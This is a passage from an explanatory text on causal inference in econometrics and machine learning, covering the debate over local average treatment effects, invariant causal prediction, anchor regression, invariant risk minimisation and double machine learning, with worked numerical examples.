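| LATE of a discount that raises attendance from 20% to 40% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 7.6 |
| LATE of a discount that raises attendance from 60% to 80% | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.4 |

Researchers can trace the curve if an instrument produces many different attendance rates among otherwise similar pupils. Raising attendance slightly from 40% brings in only pupils ranked just above 0.4, so the resulting change in average scores, divided by the change in attendance, is the marginal effect at that rank. Edward Vytlacil showed in 2002 that LATE's assumptions of independence and monotonicity already imply such a ranking, so it requires no further assumptions about how people behave.

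The data show the curve only over the range of attendance that the instrument produces. In the draft lottery, the probability of serving was far from both zero and one for every lottery number, so the data give no direct evidence about the two ends of the curve. Estimating the average effect for all men would require an assumption about the curve's shape.

Using the curve to predict the effects of a new policy also requires the curve to stay the same under that policy. This is plausible if a town offers a larger discount that changes only who attends, but less plausible if the discount attracts so many pupils that classes become crowded, because the course itself then changes. To apply the curve in another town, researchers have to assume that equally reluctant pupils with the same recorded traits gain as much there.

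### The dispute over local effects

Many economists welcomed LATE because it gave a clear meaning to instrumental-variable estimates without assuming that everyone responds alike. Deaton was not persuaded, and in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010) he imagines the World Bank asking whether China should build more railway stations to reduce poverty. The Bank's economists use as their instrument whether the government has designated a city as a special infrastructure zone. Even if a coin toss decided the designation, the estimate would give the average effect only for cities that built a station because of it. This generally differs from the average effect for all cities and from the average for the designated ones. The instrument determines which cities the estimate covers, regardless of what the Bank or the Chinese government needs to know.

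Deaton objects that researchers average over a group they did not specify in advance and never ask why the effect varies, not that the estimate is local, which is true of many methods. A station may reduce poverty through different mechanisms in different cities, and Deaton thinks researchers should mainly study these mechanisms. Heckman (2010) makes a related criticism in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. He argues that economists should first define the effect that a policy question requires and then look for a way to estimate it, but that many define the effect as whatever their estimator converges to.

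Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that instruments, experiments and more attention to research design had made empirical economics more credible. Deaton replied that credibility suffers "if the parameter being estimated is not what we want to know".

Imbens agrees that LATE is often not the effect that researchers set out to estimate, but he defends reporting it because the data may not allow a credible estimate of the effect for the whole population. If poor health kept some men out of the army whatever their lottery number, nobody observed them as soldiers, and researchers cannot use the lottery to estimate how service would have affected their earnings. Imbens would report the LATE and then, separately, any estimate for all men, along with the extra assumptions it requires. Sometimes the compliers are the group of interest, for instance if a government wants to compensate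 men whom the draft forced to serve.

Imbens also argues that several local estimates can be useful together. Suppose California is deciding whether to reduce class sizes and has studies from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut. The Tennessee study was an experiment, so its causal claim is the most secure, while the Connecticut study was more recent and covered pupils more like California's. None of the three measures the effect in California, but if all of them found that smaller classes help, the state could reasonably raise its estimate of the benefit. But Imbens worries that a preference for experiments could lead economists to neglect questions that experiments can't answer, such as the effects of mergers.

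The two sides also draw different lessons from LaLonde's test. Imbens regards the failure of the standard methods in that test as a main reason economists turned to experiments and instruments. Heckman replies that many people who compared structural estimates with experiments had not checked the models against data from before the programme. He and Joseph Hotz reported in 1989 that the models that passed such checks closely matched the experimental results. Michael Keane argues in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* that all econometric work depends heavily on assumptions made in advance, and that experimentalists do not rely on fewer of them than structural economists do.

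If the town plans to waive the reading course's fee for everyone, the fee lottery's estimate of 10 applies to exactly the pupils whom the waiver would bring in. The leaflet's estimate of 2 is just as credible but would badly mislead the town, as Deaton's objection implies. If the town plans to make the course compulsory, it will also bring in pupils who would refuse a free place. Neither instrument provides direct evidence about these pupils, so a structural model would have to rely on assumptions about them. In that case, Imbens is right that the town should see the assumptions separately from the evidence.

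### Marschak's maxim

Heckman looks for a middle ground in Marschak's observation that many policy questions do not require every structural parameter. Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, use the name *Marschak's maxim* for the rule that estimators should be chosen for their ability to answer well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. To follow it, researchers first state the policy question, then estimate only the combination of parameters needed to answer it. That combination must be invariant to the policy, but it is often much easier to identify than the separate parameters.

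*Structural Models* (Galiani and Pantano, 2021) gives the example of a government that wants to know how a general wage rise would affect working hours. If each extra dollar of hourly pay leads people to work half an hour more a week, a two-dollar rise adds one hour. Researchers can estimate this slope from exogenous variation in wages without knowing how workers weigh income against leisure. But the slope may not be enough to predict the effects of a new income tax with several brackets. Someone whose earnings are just below a threshold might turn down extra hours to avoid the higher rate, so researchers may need a full model of preferences, especially if the country has never had such a tax.

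Heckman applies the maxim to LATE by explicitly modelling the choice to participate. If a discount would raise attendance at the reading course from 40% to 50%, the town can decide whether to offer it using only the marginal treatment effect between those two ranks, which averages 6.4 points. It doesn't need to know how much the keenest or most reluctant pupils gain. If it later considers making the course compulsory, it will need the rest of the curve.

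## Using stability across environments to find causal parameters

Haavelmo started from a mechanism and asked which changes would leave it intact. More recently, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction, looking for causal mechanisms by searching for relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. They collect data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, years or laboratory experiments, each with its own data distribution. The search doesn't require a causal graph, but it does assume that the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in every environment.

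### A cause and an effect of the same outcome

Let Y be the height of a river, X1 the rainfall upstream and X2 the reading of a gauge, each as a deviation from its average:

Y = X1 + N

X2 = Y + e

N is the combined effect of other influences on the river, such as releases from a dam, and e is the gauge's error. X1, N and e are independent, and X1 and N each have a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 2. The first of two stations has a good gauge, with an error variance of 0.5, and the second has a poor one, with an error variance of 2.

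The slope of Y on rainfall is 1 at both stations. The slope of Y on the gauge reading is Var(Y)/(Var(Y) + Var(e)), which is 2/2.5 = 0.8 at the first station and 2/4 = 0.5 at the second. If an analyst fits the gauge predictor at the first station and uses it at the second, its error is Y − 0.8(Y + e) = 0.2Y − 0.8e, so its average squared error is 0.04 × 2 + 0.64 × 2 = 1.36.

| Inputs | Coefficients at station 1 | Coefficients at station 2 | Squared error at station 1 | Squared error when carried to station 2 |
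|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Rainfall and gauge | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 |

Only the rainfall coefficient is the same at both stations, and only it describes what happens to the river when its input is changed. More rain raises the river, but moving the gauge's needle doesn't. The case for using rainfall alone is weaker for prediction. If the gauge's error at a new station has variance v, the two-input predictor from station 1 has a squared error of 1/9 + 4v/9 there. This is below 1, the squared error from using rainfall alone, whenever v is below 2. The predictor that includes an effect of Y is therefore more accurate unless the new gauge is much worse than the old one.

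### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the search for stable relationships into a statistical procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). In its linear form it has four steps:

1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, regress the outcome on those inputs and test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every environment.
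3. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
4. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

With plenty of data from the two stations, the gauge fails the test, both alone and together with rainfall. Rainfall alone passes, but so does the empty set, because the river's height has the same distribution at both stations. No input is in both passing sets, so ICP returns no inputs. If we add a third station where rainfall has a variance of 3, the river's height varies more there, so the empty set fails. Rainfall alone is then the only set that passes, and ICP returns rainfall.

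The last step makes the procedure cautious. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable subset. The true set of direct causes is on the list of subsets, so it survives with at least 95% probability. When it does, every reported input belongs to it. The chance of reporting any input that is not a direct cause is therefore at most 5%, however many inputs there are and however similar the environments. If the environments are too similar, ICP reports fewer causes, and with a single environment it reports none.

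The guarantee assumes that the environments do not directly affect the outcome. They may change the inputs in any way, and researchers do not have to know which inputs changed. The basic version also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the outcome and its causes. Researchers must not define the environments by the outcome or its effects, for instance by sorting the river records into days with high and low gauge readings. Selecting on the outcome in this way can make a stable relationship look unstable.

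Peters and colleagues show that ICP can find all the direct causes when, for example, a separate experiment disturbs each input. They applied the method to experiments that knocked out genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause, but ICP would report it only if every subset without it failed.

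Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that the reported set is often empty in practice. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input, from about a million for 20 inputs to about a trillion for 40.

### Anchor regression

A causal coefficient is a safe choice for prediction if the inputs could change by any amount, but most changes are smaller than that. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise between the causal coefficient and the least-squares one. Their method uses an *anchor*, a variable from outside the system that shifts the others, such as the time period or the laboratory batch. It splits each prediction error Y − bX into the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and the remainder, and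 chooses the b that minimises

average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by the anchor)²

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalises errors that vary with the anchor. As γ grows without limit, b approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which is the causal coefficient if the anchor is a valid instrument.

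In one of their examples, the anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden factor H affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and solving the minimisation gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Least squares therefore gives 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. Suppose that in new data a fixed shift takes the place of A. The squared errors are:

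| Shift in X | Least squares (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression (b = 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, but it is the best of the three only when the shift is large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the worst squared error over all shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to a size set by γ. In this example, γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error over shifts of up to about 2.2. Whoever chooses γ has to judge how large future shifts will be, because the theorem does not determine this.

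The theorem's worst-case guarantee for prediction holds even if the anchor affects Y or H directly and is therefore not a valid instrument, although in that case there may be no value of γ that recovers the causal coefficient. The causal coefficient has a narrower guarantee, which covers only shifts in X. In another example in the paper, the hidden factor shifts instead, and the causal coefficient predicts worse than least squares regardless of the size of the shift.

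### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP and anchor regression need inputs that could plausibly be causes, which the pixels of a photograph are not. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network can do well by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that the background is an unreliable clue.

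*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features, on which one and the same final predictor w is the best possible in every environment. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. The objective is:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. This problem is hard to solve because each environment's condition is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ makes the prediction itself:

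minimise Σ { R_e(Φ) + λ × [slope of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]² }

The slope in the penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in a given environment. If so, the predictor is not optimal there and incurs a penalty.

For the river, the predictor 0.8 × X2 has no penalty at the first station, but at the second the slope is 1.92 and the penalty is 3.69 × λ. Only two linear combinations of rainfall and gauge reading have no penalty at either station. One always predicts zero and has an error of 2, and the other is rainfall with a coefficient of 1. IRMv1 therefore selects rainfall if λ is large enough. ICP returns no inputs from the same two stations because it returns only those that every stable subset contains, while IRM is designed to find the most accurate stable predictor.

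That aim also makes IRM more prone to error. Suppose each station has two gauges, with error variances of 0.5 and 2 at the first station and 2 and 0.5 at the second. The average of the two readings is equally noisy at both stations, so the best coefficient on it is 0.76 at both, with a squared error of 0.48. IRM would select this predictor over rainfall, which has a squared error of 1. But if both gauges had an error variance of 5 at a third station, the squared error of the selected predictor would rise to 1.56 there.

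Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for classification, assuming unlimited data and a linear relationship between the underlying features and the observed inputs. IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only these features can have a lower training error than the invariant one. Photographs probably have far more unstable features than researchers have training environments. In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM objective and behaves like the invariant predictor on the training data. On sufficiently different data, it behaves like an ordinary predictor, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the unstable correlations reverse.

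IRMv1 has further problems because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. These failures occur even with the exact population distributions, and sampling noise makes them worse.

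### Do causal predictors transfer better?

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested on real data whether predictors built from causes hold up better in new settings. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models in some domains, such as certain groups of people, and tested them in others. They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, for example:

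- *causal* features included education and former smoking
- *arguably causal* features added those that diabetes might also affect, such as obesity and diet
- *anti-causal* features were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the training domains and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Models that used the broader set of arguably causal features did better than those limited to the strict set, and adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods typically did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

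Some of the causal sets were very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt labelled 5 of 7,491 features as causal, so those models had much less information. The small sets do not explain why the models' accuracy fell at least as much between domains, which is the harder result for the causal approach. Nastl and Hardt checked that their findings did not depend on the label of any single feature. The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes and that the mechanism is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted it, but they conclude that ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet these assumptions, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

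Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining which features' relationships with the outcome had changed. They chose three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and all-feature models. Many of the features that shifted most were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. The "causal" models therefore relied on unstable relationships and left out stable ones. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden factors affected both the features and the outcome.

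They also simulated data in which the coefficients on the non-causal features changed sign between training and testing. The causal model did better than the all-feature model when the signs changed, but worse when they didn't. This result follows almost directly from how they built the simulation, but it shows what kind of shift the causal approach is meant for. The river example has the same pattern, since the two-input predictor does worse than rainfall alone only once the gauge becomes bad enough.

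Nastl and Hardt's experiment is strong evidence against the common advice to keep only the features that experts consider causes, but weak evidence about predictors built from a complete set of causes, because it probably included none. The reply explains the result convincingly but gives no real dataset on which causal predictors perform best. Its explanation would also have been little help in choosing features in advance, because the shifts could be seen only by comparing the training domains with the new ones. Neither paper tests whether the models could predict the effect of an intervention. A model that uses blood pressure to detect diabetes may work well in every population and still be useless for deciding how to prevent the disease.

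### The cost of the search

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid checking so many subsets. They consider a simple version with two environments, linear regression, and all variances and covariances known exactly. The task is to decide whether any subset of inputs has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking one subset takes two regressions, but they prove that deciding whether such a subset exists is *NP-hard*. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even if the data identify the causal coefficients.

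The data can therefore identify a parameter that no efficient algorithm can reliably find. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general either. Gu and colleagues show that, again unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for invariant prediction can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in every case. By contrast, when the aim is only to find a few relevant variables, the lasso can predict well even if it selects some wrong ones.

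These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. Gu and colleagues propose a lasso-like penalty that is heavier on inputs whose inclusion makes predictions vary between environments. Under extra conditions, this method recovers the causal coefficients with a manageable amount of computation. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) uses an optimisation method that rules out whole groups of subsets at once and bounds how far its answer could be from the best one. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each input belongs to the stable set. They used an approximation that avoids listing the subsets to analyse gene-knockout data with 6,169 inputs.

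A limited sample creates a separate difficulty. Suppose analysts have plenty of data from old environments, a few labelled observations from a new one, and several candidate predictors that might be stable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how many new observations the analysts need in order to benefit from the best candidate. For linear regression, the number is roughly proportional to

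log(number of candidates) / margin

where the margin is the difference in squared error between the best candidate and its closest rival in the new environment. With fewer observations, no method can reliably do as well as the best candidate, even with unlimited data from the old environments.

At a new river station, the candidates might be the rainfall predictor and the two-input predictor from station 1. If the new gauge has an error variance of 0.5, the margin between them is 0.67. If the variance is 1.9, the margin is only 0.04, so the analysts need about 15 times as many observations to tell which predictor is better, but choosing the wrong one would make little difference. Causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, because large shifts produce large margins.

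### Stable predictors that are not causal

As Haavelmo warned, a relationship can be stable only because nothing has happened to disturb it. Suppose two stations have equally good river gauges, with an error variance of 0.5, but rainfall has a variance of 1 at one station and 3 at the other. At both stations, the best predictor of the river level from rainfall and the gauge reading has coefficients of 1/3 on rainfall and 2/3 on the gauge. Its squared error is 0.33, a third of the error from using rainfall alone. But an extra unit of rain raises the river by 1, not by 1/3, and changing the gauge reading does nothing to the river. Zhang and colleagues note that stable subsets of inputs can include non-causal ones unless the environments differ enough.

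Predictions from an effect can even be more stable than predictions from a cause. Suppose the dam upstream also operates more erratically at the second station, so that the variance of N rises from 1 to 2. The rainfall predictor's squared error then doubles from 1 to 2. Using the gauge reading as the prediction of the river's height gives an error of e, which has a variance of 0.5 at both stations. The change in this example acts on the outcome itself, which ICP assumes does not happen.

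Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, keep the two goals separate. Their method fits a linear predictor to two environments and adds a penalty based on how the variances and covariances differ between them. The method limits the worst-case error over a defined range of new environments, and it requires finite variances but no causal model. For the two stations with the changed dam, increasing the penalty moves the rainfall coefficient towards 0 and the gauge coefficient towards 1, which are the values for the stable predictor but not the causal one.

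Berarducci and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough to give a single answer, the limit is causal under two further conditions. The average outcome for given values of its causes must be the same in both environments, and so must the covariance between each input and the error of the causal predictor. The dam example violates the second condition, because the covariance between the gauge reading and N rises from 1 to 2.

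Causal effects can also be unstable, as the reading course showed, so a search for stability may discard a real cause whose effect varies between populations. And, as with policy regimes, past stability doesn't guarantee stability in the next environment. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that the best predictor based on a stable subset has the lowest worst-case error over all new environments in which the subset remains stable. They have to assume that it does, and they believe that without some such assumption, nobody can say anything useful about prediction in an environment with no data yet.

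## Using machine learning to estimate a parameter chosen in advance

The methods in the previous section search the data for a stable relationship. Researchers can instead define the parameter in advance, state the assumptions that identify it, and use machine learning only for the parts of the model that need no interpretation. The best-known method of this kind is *double machine learning*, also called debiased machine learning. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) developed it into a general theory in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*.

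Let Y be a child's test score, D the weekly hours of tutoring, and X everything on record about the family, such as income and the child's earlier scores. The model is:

Y = t × D + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

The parameter of interest is t, the number of points that an extra hour of tutoring adds. The functions g and m describe how scores and tutoring depend on the family, and they can have any shape. V averages zero at every value of X, and U averages zero at every combination of X and D. The condition on U allows t to be a causal effect because it rules out common causes of tutoring and scores that are missing from X.

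### Two predictions and one regression

To isolate t, average the first equation over all children with the same X. U drops out and D becomes m(X), so the average score is t × m(X) + g(X). Call this ℓ(X) and subtract it from the first equation:

Y − ℓ(X) = t × [D − m(X)] + U

The unknown g has disappeared, so a researcher can train one model to predict scores from X and another to predict tutoring from X, and then regress the first model's errors on the second's. The slope is the estimate of t. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that if both models are linear regressions, this slope equals the coefficient on D in an ordinary regression of Y on D and X. But the models can also be random forests, neural networks or anything else that predicts well.

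Neither model will be exactly right. Let a(X) be the error in the predicted tutoring and b(X) the error in the predicted score. The two residuals are then V − a and tV + U − b. If the models come from other children's data, a and b are unrelated to these children's U and V, and with plenty of data the slope differs from t by:

(E[ab] − t × E[a²]) / (E[V²] + E[a²])

The method works because the numerator contains only the product of the two errors and the squared error in predicting D, both of which are very small when the errors are small.

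Suppose t = 1, m(X) = X and g(X) = 2X, so ℓ(X) = 3X, and X and V each have a variance of 1. If a penalty shrinks the predictions of m(X) and ℓ(X) by 10%, to 0.9X and 2.7X, the slope from double machine learning is too high by (0.03 − 0.01)/1.01, or about 0.02. A simpler method is to estimate g directly with the same 10% shrinkage, subtract 1.8X from the score, and regress the result on tutoring itself. The leftover 0.2X is correlated with tutoring, so this slope is too high by 0.1. If the shrinkage falls from 10% to 1%, the error of the simpler method falls tenfold to 0.01, while the error of double machine learning falls a hundredfold to 0.0002.

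The difference matters more in large samples. Sampling noise in t shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly. Suppose they shrink in proportion to n^(−0.3) and the sample grows from 10,000 to a million children. The noise falls by a factor of 10, but the bias of the simpler method falls by a factor of only about 4. The simpler method's confidence intervals therefore narrow faster than its bias shrinks, and they become increasingly likely to miss the true value. The products of errors fall by a factor of about 16, faster than the noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the bias from these products becomes negligible relative to the noise if both prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). If the researcher knows m exactly, as in an experiment with known assignment probabilities, then a = 0 and the bias disappears however poor the score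 predictions are.

A single penalised regression of Y on D and X can estimate t badly. The penalty is meant to improve the prediction of Y, and it can shrink t like any other coefficient. It can also drop a family trait that is strongly correlated with tutoring, since tutoring can stand in for that trait, just as one house characteristic stood in for another in the lasso example. The coefficient on tutoring then picks up the trait's effect. Double machine learning reduces this risk because it also fits a model that predicts tutoring, and that model is likely to keep a trait so strongly correlated with it.

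### Why each observation needs models trained on others

A flexible model partly memorises its training data. Suppose the score model moves each prediction 20% of the way from ℓ(X) to the child's actual score, while the tutoring model is exactly right. The score residual is then 0.8 × (tV + U), and the estimated slope is 0.8t rather than t, because the score model has already fitted some of the variation that tutoring should explain.

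To prevent this, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the children at random into, say, five groups.
2. For each group, train both models on the other four groups.
3. Use these models to compute the residuals for the children in that group.
4. Pool the residuals of all five groups and run the final regression.

This procedure, called *cross-fitting*, uses every child in the final regression. For each child, the memorised noise comes from other children, so it is unrelated to that child's residuals. Under the theory's conditions, researchers can calculate standard errors as if they had known ℓ and m.

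Ahrens and colleagues tested the importance of cross-fitting in a simulation with 1,000 observations and a true effect of zero. They used boosted trees (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to combine 200 candidate instruments, only six of which carried any information, into one. Without cross-fitting, the average error was 0.37, and none of the thousand 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained it.

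The random division of the data adds some noise to the estimate. In an analysis of how a hospital stay affects medical spending, five different divisions of the same data gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median estimate.

### When the effect varies

The equation with a single t assumes that tutoring helps every child equally. If the effect varies, the slope is a weighted average of the effects, with more weight on children whose treatment is harder to predict from X. In the reading-course example, the course adds 10 points for type A and 2 for type B, and the two types are equally common. Suppose 50% of type A and 10% of type B attend. The variance of attendance is 0.25 for type A and 0.09 for type B, so the slope is (0.25 × 10 + 0.09 × 2)/0.34 = 7.9.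 The average effect is 6, so the slope differs from it even with perfect predictions.

For a treatment that people either get or do not get, researchers can estimate the ordinary average effect with a different formula. Let f(1, X) and f(0, X) be the predicted scores with and without the course, and m(X) the predicted probability of attending. The estimate is the average over all pupils of:

f(1, X) − f(0, X) + D × [Y − f(1, X)]/m(X) − (1 − D) × [Y − f(0, X)]/(1 − m(X))

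The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the prediction errors. Suppose a quarter of the pupils of some type attend, and f(1, X) is 2 points too low for that type. The third term then averages 0.25 × 2/0.25 = 2 across all pupils of that type, which cancels the error. The remaining bias again depends on a product of errors. But the formula divides by m(X) and 1 − m(X), so it becomes unstable when almost all or almost none of the pupils of some type attend.

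Ahrens and colleagues tried the formula on simulated data based on 9,915 American households, in which eligibility for a retirement savings plan raised financial assets by $6,889 on average.

| Estimate | Cross-fitting | Average error | 95% intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| Full formula | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Predicted effect only | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
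| Predicted effect only | No | $644 | 81.5% |

All four rows use the same kind of forest with the same settings. Most of the improvement here comes from the correction, whereas in the simulation with 200 instruments it came from cross-fitting.

### Twelve learners, twelve answers

The theory guarantees good results only if the predictions are accurate enough, which is harder to achieve with real data than in that simulation. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a 2020 study by Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, which estimated how much faster employers fill a job if they pay more on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Better-paid jobs may also be harder, so X includes each job's title, description and keywords, which a language model converts into numbers. Both the time to fill the job and the pay are in logarithms, so t is roughly the percentage change in time for a 1% rise in pay.

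On 258,352 observations, 12 learners gave estimates of t ranging from −3.9 to 2.1. At the lowest estimate, a 1% rise in pay fills a job about 4% sooner, and at the highest, the job takes about 2% longer to fill. Cross-fitting helps to choose between the learners because it shows how well each one predicts jobs outside its training data. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 86% of the variance in time and 74% of the variance in pay, and their estimates were all between −0.04 and −0.06. The neural networks, which produced both extreme estimates, explained less than 4% of the variance in time and less than 22% of the variance in pay. Combining the learners, with the most weight on the best predictors, gave an estimate of −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020. Workers on the site therefore seem to respond very little to pay, as the original study also concluded.

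A researcher who had tried only one neural network might have published a very different number. Ahrens and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of learner and treating large disagreements as a warning. A larger sample may not solve the problem. *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals of Double Machine Learning* (2026) compared simulated samples of 1,000 and 3,000 observations and found that the larger samples did not necessarily bring the share of intervals containing the true effect closer to 95%. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) shows that related estimators can also disagree in samples of ordinary size even though they agree in very large ones.

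### What prediction cannot fix

Even if both models are perfect, the records may leave out parents' help, as in the first town of the tutoring example. If tutoring and help are related in the same way among families with the same X, the regression of residuals again gives a slope of 2 instead of 1. Double machine learning removes the error from estimating ℓ and m badly, but not the bias from a common cause that is missing from X. It also doesn't determine whether a variable belongs in X. If the records include a consequence of both treatment and outcome, such as the clinic visit in the drug example, a flexible learner will use it because it improves prediction.

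The meaning of t therefore comes from the assumptions, not from the algorithm. In the MTurk study, t measures how strongly workers respond to pay only if the job descriptions capture everything that affects both the pay and the time to fill the job. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that without such an assumption, the same calculation for a yes-or-no treatment measures an association, which they suggest calling an "average predictive effect". Researchers who doubt the assumption but have a valid instrument can also predict the instrument from X. They then divide the covariance between the instrument's and outcome's residuals by the covariance between the instrument's and treatment's residuals. In either case, the result describes the population in the data and may not hold elsewhere.

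### Networks that output a model's parameters

Flexible learners can also estimate how a structural parameter varies from person to person. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, do this with data from an experiment in which a South African lender offered customers loans at random interest rates. A standard economic model of the decision to apply is

probability of applying = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ₁ + θ₂ × r]))

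where r is the interest rate, θ₁ reflects how much a customer wants a loan, and θ₂ how sensitive the customer is to its price. The usual model has one value of each for everybody. Farrell and colleagues replace them with functions θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) of the customer's traits x, and in the case of θ₁ also of the advertising that the customer received.

A neural network estimates both functions. It takes the traits as input and passes them through hidden layers to a layer with two outputs, θ₁ and θ₂. A final layer inserts these and the interest rate into the formula above. Training adjusts the weights so that the resulting probabilities fit the customers' decisions. Because the interest rate enters only in the final layer, the network can learn which customers are sensitive to price but can't change the form of the response.

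Suppose the network outputs θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = −10 for one customer, and −2.6 and −2.5 for another. At a rate of 8%, both have a 5.7% chance of applying. At 12%, the first customer's chance falls to 3.9% and the second's only to 5.2%. The two outputs mean the same thing as in the original model, and the weights in the hidden layers need no interpretation.

Farrell and colleagues estimate that, among 40,507 high-risk customers, raising the rate by one percentage point lowers the chance of applying by an average of 0.26 percentage points (95% interval 0.17 to 0.35). A simple model with the same parameters for everyone gives a similar average, 0.25, but the network's estimates differ considerably between customers. With further assumptions about defaults and costs, Farrell and colleagues calculate the most profitable rate for each customer, which averages 14.3%.

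To show why they impose a formula, Farrell and colleagues also fitted a random forest and ordinary neural networks that predict applications directly from the interest rate. A forest's predictions are flat beyond the highest rate in the data, so predicted revenue keeps rising with the rate and the best rate is infinite. One of the networks closely matched the economic model within the range of the data but gave very different answers outside it. These results are a good argument for using some economic structure, but they do not establish that this formula is right. Data on the rates the lender offered cannot confirm how customers would respond to much higher ones. Farrell and colleagues accept this, writing that structure comes from economic theory and is not typically diagnosed from data.

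*Causal forests*, which grew out of work by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey (2018), are probably the closest alternative. A causal forest is built to split people into groups with different treatment effects, rather than different outcomes as in an ordinary random forest. In the reading-course example, it would tend to split pupils by the number of books at home, because those with few books gain much more. To estimate the effect for a new pupil, it compares pupils who attended with those who did not, giving more weight to those who often end up in the same group as the new pupil. Researchers can then calculate a confidence interval for the effect on pupils with particular traits. Farrell and colleagues focus instead on averages over the whole population, such as expected profit. Causal forests require the same identifying assumptions as any other estimate of a causal effect.

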